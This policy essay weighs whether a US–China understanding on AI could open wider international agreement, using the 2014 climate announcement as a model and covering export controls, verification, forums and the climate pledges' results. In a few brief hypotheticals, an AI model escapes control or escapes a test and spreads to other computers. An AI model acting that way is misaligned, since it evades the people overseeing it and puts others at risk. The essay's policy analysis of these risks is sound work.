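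Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development in this way. The calculation treats the claims as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China will be less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate. The figure is one researcher's judgment, but it gives reason to doubt that MAIM already exists. Fear of sabotage could also lead to war as easily as to an agreement. Climate negotiators in 2014 did not have to consider this risk, because no government was likely to bomb another's coal plants.

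### Nuclear weapons after advanced AI

Fearon rejects the assumption behind much of this debate, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, could dominate the others. To escape nuclear retaliation, that country would still have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in a single attack or build an almost perfect defence.

A successful first strike would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile missile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could make the strike harder still by using decoys, moving its weapons at random, and keeping their control systems off any network.

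A defence would have to stop every means of delivering nuclear weapons, including missiles. Even if AI made missile defence nearly perfect, a rival could hide small nuclear devices in ships or smuggle them into the country. Fearon concludes that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power or force it to give way on its most important interests.

If nuclear weapons keep both countries safe from conquest, a lead in AI (V) is worth less and falling behind (D) does less harm, which weakens the case for racing. Suppose V falls from 10 to 4 and D from 30 to 8, while L stays at 50. The expected loss pL is still 5, but it now exceeds V, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Each side must still be 75% confident that the other will cooperate.

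The same argument also removes one possible reason to negotiate, because a government that feels protected by its nuclear weapons may see less need to limit its rival's AI. The mutual vulnerability Fearon describes comes from those weapons, and China and the United States have lived with it for decades without an agreement on AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Fearon about the facts. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and no experiment can settle whether it could. Fearon's case seems stronger for the near future, because even a brilliant plan to defeat deterrence would depend on a lot of hardware that somebody has to build and operate. But he accepts that AI could help the side that adopts it first in a conventional war, for example over Taiwan, and could lead to an expensive and risky nuclear build-up.

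Leaders may not share his confidence either. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what governments believe AI can do. He advises the United States, which leads in AI, not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, but notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investment.

### Belief in a lead, and export controls

Neither government seems to fear a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that American officials and company leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts expect a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr finds this reassuring, because governments that are not afraid are unlikely to attack. The same confidence is less encouraging for an agreement, since each side thinks it can do well without one.

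Chinese experts may also be less worried about superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more often sceptical that current methods will produce it. If so, the two governments could be like the two countries that put p at 0.1 and 0.04.

American export controls are the clearest sign that Washington values its lead in AI. They began in 2022, when the Biden administration required licences to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump relaxed them in December 2025 by letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

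In November 2026, US policy moved the other way. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. These companies had been able to rent computing power abroad that they could not buy at home. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the government issued the rule as Trump was preparing to meet Xi. That same week, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

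The United States tries to keep the most useful AI equipment out of China's hands. Climate policy in 2014 included nothing similar. The two countries did fight over trade in solar panels, but the United States benefited when China built more wind farms and nuclear plants, because China then burned less coal. In AI, Chinese officials can reasonably ask why the United States is working so hard to stay ahead if it fears a common danger.

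Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that many people in China believe American talk of security conceals a plan to contain their country, so each side judges any proposal first by whether it would help the other. Xiao adds that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust, whereas Chinese diplomats more often expect trust to come before cooperation. Xiao still supports limited exchanges on accidents, misuse and crisis communication, which would not require much trust.

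McGuire's plan to tighten export controls until China fears American AI would deliberately make China even more vulnerable relative to the United States. China might then negotiate, but it might also race harder, as the Soviet Union did after 1946. The American lead may not last either. In their chapter on arms control, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the two countries to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, because the controls have not stopped China from catching up. If so, the controls would have lost some goodwill without giving China a lasting reason to make concessions.

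### Checking what the other side does

A promise of restraint is worth more if others can check it, and emissions are fairly easy to check. Analysts can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas it burns, and compare its figures with other countries' records of fuel sold to it. Official data can still be wrong. In 2015, for example, China sharply raised its figures for past coal use.

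Scientists can check emissions by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that the Montreal Protocol had banned, were rising. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Carbon dioxide is harder to trace because forests, soils and oceans also absorb and release it. But emissions change slowly, so a government loses little if it discovers cheating a year or two late.

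A hidden AI project could matter much sooner than hidden emissions, and outsiders would find it harder to detect. Vaynman and Volpe say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can look identical, and governments and companies use both throughout the economy. An inspector would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which could reveal military or commercial secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or software.

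The most basic current proposals concern chips. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. An AI system that reported only whether a data centre was breaking the rules might expose fewer secrets than a human inspector, though both governments would have to trust the system. Delaney suggests that a country whose data centres came under attack might continue training in hardened underground sites or spread it across many places. Either step would probably also make inspection harder.

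On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain companies that rent out its chips to use a tool that verifies users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The tool might show that such checks are practical on a large scale, but Nvidia announced it as a way to enforce American export controls, so China has little reason to welcome it. It also covers only one company's chips, and knowing users' identities and locations does not reveal what they are training.

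Another proposal would give extra scrutiny to models that need very large amounts of computing power. GCSP reports that a South Korean decree and a Chinese standards framework both set a threshold near 10²⁶ operations, and that a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar one. A common threshold would help governments agree on which models to discuss. But better algorithms let developers build stronger models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss some of the most capable ones. Rules that require companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours have a different weakness, because other governments would depend on the honesty of whoever files the report.

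Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable rather than try to control AI in general. It could use, for instance, watermarks, separate hardware or special safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. If military systems were easier to identify, governments could negotiate limits on them. However, a state could cheat by leaving the marks off, and the proposal does little about a civilian model that escapes control.

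Rules on how people use AI are especially hard to check. After Trump and Xi met in November, American officials said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. An observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer considered the decision carefully or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

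Some promises would be easier to verify than others. Governments can already see large data centres from above, and they may be able to count the chips inside. But they are far from being able to confirm what a rival's models can do or how its army uses them. An early agreement would therefore have to cover things outsiders can observe, or promises each side has its own reasons to keep.

### When safety research makes AI more powerful

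In the 2014 announcement, the United States and China treated exchanging technology as an advantage, since both stood to benefit if Chinese engineers learned to capture carbon more cheaply. Sharing AI safety research, however, could help a rival build stronger systems.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples of AI safety methods that can also serve other purposes. Developers use human feedback to teach models to behave well, but the same method can teach a model to follow Communist Party ideology. A test that measures how well a model carries out cyberattacks can also help train it to carry them out. Safety research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips.

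Safer technology can also encourage people to take more risks. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not share this technology with Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Similarly, an army that trusted its AI more might use it in more dangerous places.

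RAND argues that a lead of only a few months could matter, even if China's researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway. It recommends that the two countries begin with less technical subjects, including how to manage risks, define dangerous thresholds and report accidents. The United States could learn something too, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

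This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out some of the most useful information. If an American company found a simple way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, the United States would be safer if Chinese companies used it too. Officials would need to judge such cases one at a time. The nuclear locks show that rivals can sometimes both benefit from sharing a safety measure. RAND notes that American and Soviet experts had been talking for years before they cooperated on the locks, and that a lack of earlier contact made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder.

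### Signs that leaders see the danger as shared

Public statements are weak evidence of leaders' intentions because they are easy to make. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). Two months later, Bessent described the leaders' agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions, even as their countries competed for supremacy in AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A leader who wanted only to slow the other country down, or to look responsible, could have said the same things.

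Actions that require some sacrifice would be more convincing. A government might delay a leading model from one of its own companies because tests showed it could help terrorists, and then share the results with the other government. It might promptly report an accident in one of its laboratories, even an embarrassing one. It might open some of its data centres to the same checks it wanted from its rival. A government that thought only its rival was dangerous would have little reason to do any of these things.

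If both countries sent technical experts to the talks, as only the Americans did in Geneva in 2024, and kept meeting through a dispute over Taiwan or chips, that would suggest each government valued the talks for its own safety. The experts could run the same tests on similar models and compare their estimates of how likely a disaster is. Close estimates would make it more plausible that the two countries are in an assurance game, while a wide gap would suggest that they need to discuss the evidence before discussing promises.

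A serious AI accident would test whether US and Chinese leaders saw the danger as shared, especially if it harmed people in both countries. They would then exchange information about the cause and restrict similar systems at home, but if they saw mainly a contest, they would blame the other side or use its difficulties to get further ahead.

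## What a US–China understanding on AI could open

When Obama and Xi announced their climate targets, UN negotiators already had a mandate to write an agreement, a deadline, and a format in which each country would choose its own target. The two presidents could help by announcing their targets early and agreeing on a phrase that other countries could use. There is no such negotiation on AI. The two governments have put only a few sentences about AI in writing, and most of the international bodies that might take them up cannot negotiate rules.

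### What the two governments wrote down and what they only said

After the Geneva talks of 14 May 2024, the two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. Geopolitechs found no joint project or set of rules in either. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls. China also wanted the UN to play the central role in setting wider rules, based on "broad consensus" rather than the views of a few countries. The Americans did not endorse this and seemed wary of words such as "rules" and "standards".

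The statement on nuclear weapons came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House (2024) reported that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same commitment, but the presidents signed nothing. The statement covers the decision to launch but does not mention the warning systems and analysis a president would rely on to make it, where armed forces are more likely to use AI.

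Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this a few days later in a brief answer to a reporter (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no formal announcement at first, and the American version came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They began about four months later, during a round of trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

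Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced the most specific written result. Item seven in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same arrangements as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list refers only to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts it quoted thought the working-level contacts could make relations more stable.

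On 10 November Bessent described what Washington wanted from the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents. A longer version of the story, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

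The accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November are harder to reconcile. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used a firmer phrase but listed no guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), said the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a term covering the whole relationship.

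Bessent described the agreement on military AI the next day in a CNBC interview. Voice of America (2026) noted that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent's wording also varied. In AsiaOne's quotes from the interview, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but the ban on autonomy applies to "major military actions". A drone that selects a vehicle to attack is making a military decision, but few officers would call the strike a major action. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the two presidents meant to cover such a strike.

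### Comparison with the 2014 text

The table compares these results with the climate announcement.

| Understanding | Form | Numbers | Dates | Wider agreement it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, November 2014 | Joint text | 26–28% cut in US emissions; about 20% non-fossil energy in China | 2025 and "around 2030" | UN agreement in Paris in 2015 |
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Separate accounts with the same commitment | None | None | None |
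| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Separate statements | None | Next exchange in November 2026 | None |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken | None | None | None |

The United States and China have not agreed on any numerical terms for AI, although the subject allows for them. Governments already use numbers in their own AI rules, such as computing thresholds and deadlines for reporting incidents.

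The September arrangements look more like the climate working group of 2013 than the announcement that followed in 2014. The AI dialogue could develop the same way, but officials at the climate talks knew which UN conference they were preparing for.

### The forums that exist

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, whose speech emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General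 Assembly has not yet authorised any later session.

The UN has also created a forty-member scientific panel with a three-year term. Its first report highlighted how far the ability to control AI agents lags behind their capabilities. The panel's leaders, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The IPCC similarly avoids recommending policies, and governments have still used its reports as a common starting point.

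The AI summits have moved from Bletchley to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and their emphasis has shifted from extreme risks towards investment and development. Because each host sets the agenda, the summits are easy to join, but no negotiation continues from one to the next. A country could refuse to sign the Paris declaration and still attend the New Delhi summit without having to explain why.

Washington and Beijing are also each building their own groups. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June meeting. Neither group has a mandate to limit dangerous AI.

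The UN talks on autonomous weapons have something closer to a negotiating mandate. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. But the group works by consensus, so any country can block a result, and its mandate covers only weapons.

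On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea.

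| Forum | Mandate | Deadline | Membership | Form of commitment | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, November 2014 | Negotiate a climate agreement for all countries | December 2015 | Nearly every state | Targets each country sets for itself | National reports; review of new targets under negotiation |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss AI governance | None; next session May 2027 | 193 states | None | None |
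| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence | Yearly reports for three years | 40 experts | None | Reviews the science, not governments |
| AI summits | Set by each host | None | Varies | Voluntary declarations | No common system |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation and development | None for safety rules | 29 signatories | Founding agreement | No review of safety measures announced |
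| Autonomous weapons talks | Draft elements of an instrument by consensus | Report due November 2026 | Members of the 1980 convention | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris Call | Encourage testing and incident alerts | None | 6 countries, 10 companies | Voluntary promises | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Guterres's proposal | None from governments so far | November 2027, as proposed | Open to all countries | Undecided | Independent oversight, as proposed |

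No AI forum combines wide membership, a general mandate to negotiate and a deadline. AI diplomacy is therefore closest to where climate diplomacy stood in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment and the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a convention. Governments had a text ready to sign by June 1992. The AI panel has now published its first report, but governments have not opened similar negotiations.

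A US–China understanding might help turn the UN's Global Dialogue into a negotiation. The two governments could, for example, sponsor a General Assembly resolution to start talks there on one or two narrow subjects. The Assembly can decide by majority, so a few opponents could not block the resolution. But the United States, whose sponsorship would be necessary, has rejected the idea of global AI governance. In 2014, by contrast, both countries wanted a climate treaty, though they disagreed about its terms.

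### What followed the nuclear statement

The November 2024 statement is the only US–China commitment on AI old enough to test whether other governments adopt such agreements. If they do so readily, they should have adopted this one, since it is short, requires little of them and is hard to oppose in public.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2024 about sixty countries endorsed a blueprint on military AI in Seoul that contained much the same principle. China took part in that summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Xi accepted the principle two months later in Lima. In this case, a wider group moved first and the bilateral statement then brought in China.

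There is little sign that the statement then brought in any others. Russia is the most important country missing from the commitment, because it has nearly as many nuclear warheads as the United States and China together. In May 2026, eighteen months after Lima, Sun Chenghao was still proposing that the two countries take the principle to Russia, Britain and France and into UN forums, which suggests that this work was not yet well under way.

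In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called on every nuclear power to keep such systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China appears to have abstained, although the American and Chinese presidents had endorsed a similar commitment to human control a year earlier.

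The resolution asked for more than the Lima statement. It covered whole command systems, including the parts that collect and analyse information, and its sponsors linked it to nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers usually resist. The United States also had a new president, and that month it voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons too, after supporting similar ones in 2023 and 2024. The votes are therefore weak evidence that Washington had abandoned human control, and better evidence that a sentence agreed by two leaders did little to commit their diplomats elsewhere.

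Another chance came in February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles, and the United States and China did not.

Supporters of a bilateral start have one better example, a pair of AI resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. The American one, adopted in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. The two governments' agreement probably made consensus easier, because smaller countries did not have to choose between them. But the resolutions were general and non-binding, and they came before the nuclear statement, which the White House described as building on them.

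Part of the difference from 2014 was opportunity. Within weeks of the climate announcement, delegates at the COP in Lima needed a phrase that the United States and China could both accept. After the nuclear statement, there was no conference where delegates needed such a phrase. American and Chinese officials would have had to create the opportunity themselves, and their governments stopped meeting on AI soon afterwards.

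### Carry-over from the 2026 summits

The climate announcement influenced a UN text within a few weeks. It is early to judge the 2026 summits, but the best candidate for a similar effect is the Paris Call. On 9 November, about six weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to set up their incident channel, its signatories promised to share alerts about serious AI incidents.

The Paris Call's resemblance to the Washington agreement probably owes little to the two presidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, incident sharing was already among the main AI subjects at the G7 summit in France that June, before the agreement. France later hosted the launch of the Paris Call, so the idea could have passed more simply from the summit to the call. The call is also unlikely to be an extension of the US–China deal because neither country signed it.

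Guterres's appeal came four days after the Shenzhen meeting, but he had already called for a global governance system in Geneva in July, so the timing alone is very weak evidence that the meeting prompted it. The growth of the Chinese and American groups is even weaker evidence that US–China talks encourage wider cooperation. Countries were joining the groups in June and July, before the resumed bilateral dialogue had met, and the two groups compete for influence.

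A clearer effect would be a third government asking to join the incident channel, or a UN text repeating the human-control formula from Shenzhen. The second is difficult because no formula has been published, and a treasury secretary's remarks on television are harder for governments to copy than a sentence in a joint text.

### Who else has to agree

The United States and China alone fell well short of Milkoreit's 55% threshold for a climate k-group, a set of countries just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its members. But they easily pass that threshold in AI. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. American and Chinese companies also build nearly all the leading models.

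The same rule, however, would wrongly make the United States a k-group of one, since Washington does not think it worthwhile to restrain its companies while China's continue. The rule works for emissions because they add up, so a country that produces 15% of the world's carbon dioxide is responsible for roughly that share of the yearly problem. But a model built by a country with 15% of the world's computing power might be as useful to a terrorist as any American model. Whether two countries are enough therefore depends on what the agreement is for.

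**Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.** A government that makes this commitment lowers its risk of starting a war by mistake even if no other government does the same, so two countries can easily begin. But the commitment protects the world from an automated launch only if all nine nuclear-armed states keep it, and several of them have little AI computing power. An agreement limited to the leaders in AI would leave out Russia, whose participation matters most.

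The United States and China might be able to slow the most advanced AI training on their own for a time, because nobody else has enough computing power to take over the lead quickly. How long depends on how fast developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose a company in a third country has a tenth of the computing power needed for today's best model. If the amount needed halves every year, the company can build an equivalent in a little over three years. If it falls to a sixth every year, it takes about fifteen months. (The time in years is log 10 divided by the log of the factor by which the amount needed falls each year.) The two countries would have to use that time to bring others into the agreement.

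Governments that supply chips and chipmaking equipment could make it hard for a third competitor to catch up with the United States and China by refusing to equip countries outside an agreement. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and important materials and equipment from Japan. Washington already works with many of these governments through Pax Silica, an American-led supply group. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. China would be suspicious of a safety rule enforced by such a group, so the suppliers would need a role that Beijing could accept.

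The United States and China could do a great deal to keep dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists, but they could not do it alone. Their developers could test models before publishing the weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model, but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also publish models, and a group that already has a capable model can use it in any country. Hospitals, gene-synthesis companies and network operators everywhere would still need their own protection.

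**Warning others about accidents.** The United States and China could extend their incident channel to other countries. An AI agent that escapes a test in California may enter a computer in Brazil, and the countries that most need a warning may have no large AI company. Adding them would be easy, since a country can receive an alert without accepting limits on its own technology.

The computing figures also do not show all dependence on other countries. They cover only the largest known machines, and a data centre in one country can serve a company in another.

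Chinese experts differ over how much the two powers can settle. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, wrote in May 2026 that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University agreed that the two should cooperate on serious risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but argued that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club. Cai also expected China to reject a framework in which the United States alone defined the risks.

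Governments other than those of the United States and China may want help building AI capacity more than they want safety. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank such help first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty won members partly by offering money or technology, so an AI agreement would probably have to do the same. The United States and China now offer such benefits separately. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test an American-funded system for speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, and China has published a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas. A government can accept help from either country, or both, without promising to test AI models.

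### An AI counterpart to the 2014 announcement

The most plausible AI counterpart to the climate announcement would be a joint text of a page or two in which each government described what it would require of its own companies. It would leave out export controls, as Singer and several others recommend, and would not limit the overall power of models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, but a substantive text would probably take longer to prepare, as the climate announcement did.

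The United States already has a policy to build on. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to thirty days' access to the most advanced models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order does not mention testing, and it is unclear whether its access system will connect with the center's work. A useful American pledge would connect the two. The government would say that it intends to test every model covered by the order, by a fixed date, for the ability to help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

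China could promise equivalent tests by the same date, especially for models whose weights a company plans to publish. The two pledges would differ, as the climate targets did. An American company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault after release, while a Chinese company that publishes them needs to find it beforehand. Each government would also have reason to keep its pledge even if the other did not, because a dangerous model could harm its own citizens.

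The text could put three existing ideas into a more definite form:

- Each side would report serious incidents through the September channel within 72 hours, and both would publish how many alerts they had sent each year.
- They would write the nuclear and military commitments in identical words, say what "major military action" means, and invite other nuclear powers to adopt the text.
- They would support a wider negotiation by name, with a date. The Global Dialogue's session in May 2027 could prepare a mandate for the General Assembly to adopt that autumn.

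The last of these most resembles the 2014 announcement and is the least likely to appear. Trump rejects global regulation, and China prefers a UN process with a broad agenda on development. A compromise might link regulation and development, much as the phrase on "national circumstances" linked the commitments of rich and poor countries. For instance, the two governments could agree that countries would accept testing and reporting duties according to the AI they develop or host, and that those with the most advanced industries would help others use AI safely. A country with no frontier company would then have few duties and receive some help. Such wording would give delegates in New York a starting point, even if Washington and Beijing interpreted it differently.

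If Trump would not accept the treaty goal, the two countries could still publish their testing pledges, which would be worth doing for its own sake. The pledges would be a counterpart to the two emissions targets, but the announcement would lack a counterpart to the promise to work for an agreement in Paris. Other governments would have to find their own reasons to follow and a forum for doing so.

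### What would show that it was working

The earliest sign that a US–China understanding on AI had opened the way to wider agreement would be other international texts reusing its wording. This might take longer than it did for the 2014 climate announcement's formula on differentiation, but if no UN resolution or summit declaration had used any of the wording within a year, it would be hard to argue that the understanding had opened much.

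Votes would be a more demanding test. If the United States switched from opposing to supporting a resolution on AI in nuclear command, and China also voted for it, their private understanding would have changed their public policy. A similarly worded pledge from Russia or India would be even stronger evidence, especially if their officials cited the joint text.

Researchers could also compare national rules from before and after a US–China understanding. Australia and Singapore made climate pledges that resembled the 2014 targets. The AI equivalent would be a third country adopting the two powers' testing threshold or reporting deadline. Researchers would need to check earlier drafts of that country's rules to judge whether the joint text was responsible, because many governments are already copying rules from the European Union, California and one another.

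The incident channel would show its value if one government warned the other about a failure at one of its own companies before the company or a newspaper made it public, and the other used the warning to protect its networks rather than its reputation. The number of alerts matters less, because officials can fill a channel with trivial reports.

The most important sign that a US–China understanding could lead to a wider agreement would be a negotiating mandate with a deadline. Further summits, longer lists of signatories and new members of Pax Silica or the World AI Cooperation Organization could all come without one. If the UN General Assembly adopted such a mandate with both countries among its sponsors, their next joint announcement could contribute to a negotiation among many countries.

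## How long the pledges lasted

The United States missed its 2025 target by a wide margin. China's two targets run to 2030, and it is already years ahead of schedule. In 2014, Krauthammer and other American critics had complained that China promised too little and the United States too much.

| Target from 2014 | Latest result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 18% below in 2025 | Missed |
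| China's carbon dioxide to peak "around 2030" | Roughly flat since March 2024 | Probably met early |
| About 20% non-fossil energy in China by 2030 | 19.8% in 2024 | Almost certainly met early |

### The American target

The 18% is an estimate by Rhodium Group, an American research firm. Emissions would have had to be about a tenth lower to reach even the weaker end of the target. The official target subtracts the carbon that American forests absorb. Rhodium does not say whether its estimate does the same, but the difference could change the result by only a few percentage points. Emissions in 2025 were roughly at the level the country had earlier set as its goal for 2020.

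US emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025. A cold winter increased heating, and natural gas prices rose 58% from the very low levels of 2024, so power companies burned more coal. Even without that increase, emissions would have been only about 20% below the 2005 level. Rhodium also found that the policies of Trump's second term had hardly affected the 2025 figure. The shortfall had built up over a decade. Meeting the target required cuts of 2.3–2.8% a year, but emissions have fallen by about 1% a year since their peak in 2007.

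Rhodium now expects American emissions to be 26–35% below the 2005 level in 2035. At the low end of that forecast, the United States would reach its 2025 target ten years late. The firm had forecast a 38–56% reduction a year before, and lowered its estimate largely because Congress cut tax credits for clean energy and the Trump administration repealed climate regulations.

Other countries may also find it harder to track American emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency released its inventory for 2023 only after a freedom of information request forced it to, and Rhodium thinks the agency may publish no more under this administration. The 2014 announcement gave China no right to check American figures, so China has no claim to them now.

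### The Chinese targets

Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimates China's emissions every quarter from official and commercial data. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that they fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 0.5% over the first nine months. *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates a fall of 0.3% in 2025. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) instead found slow growth in 2024 and 2025, and projects a fall of 0.9% in 2026. The two sources disagree about whether emissions rose or fell slightly in 2025, but both show that China's rapid growth in emissions has ended.

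Emissions may still rise again after a plateau. Glen Peters, a climate researcher at CICERO in Norway, warned in the Global Carbon Project's announcement that a one-year drop in world emissions is not a peak unless lasting changes in the economy cause it. Some of China's recent decline looks temporary. The war on Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and China's oil use fell by 9% in the second quarter of 2026. *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) attributes only about a third of the drop in oil consumption over the first half of the year to the growing use of electric vehicles.

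Other causes should last longer. By September 2026, 67% of new passenger cars sold in China were electric. In the third quarter, output from solar, wind and nuclear power grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand. But China had 204 gigawatts of coal plants under construction in mid-2026. Although Xi promised in 2021 that coal use would gradually fall between 2026 and 2030, China's new plans say only that it will "enter a plateau".

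China's emissions have probably peaked, and the International Energy Agency expects a peak before 2030, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports. The 2014 pledge set no limit on the level of emissions, so a rebound would not necessarily break it. China would still meet the pledge if emissions rose to a new high in 2028 and then fell.

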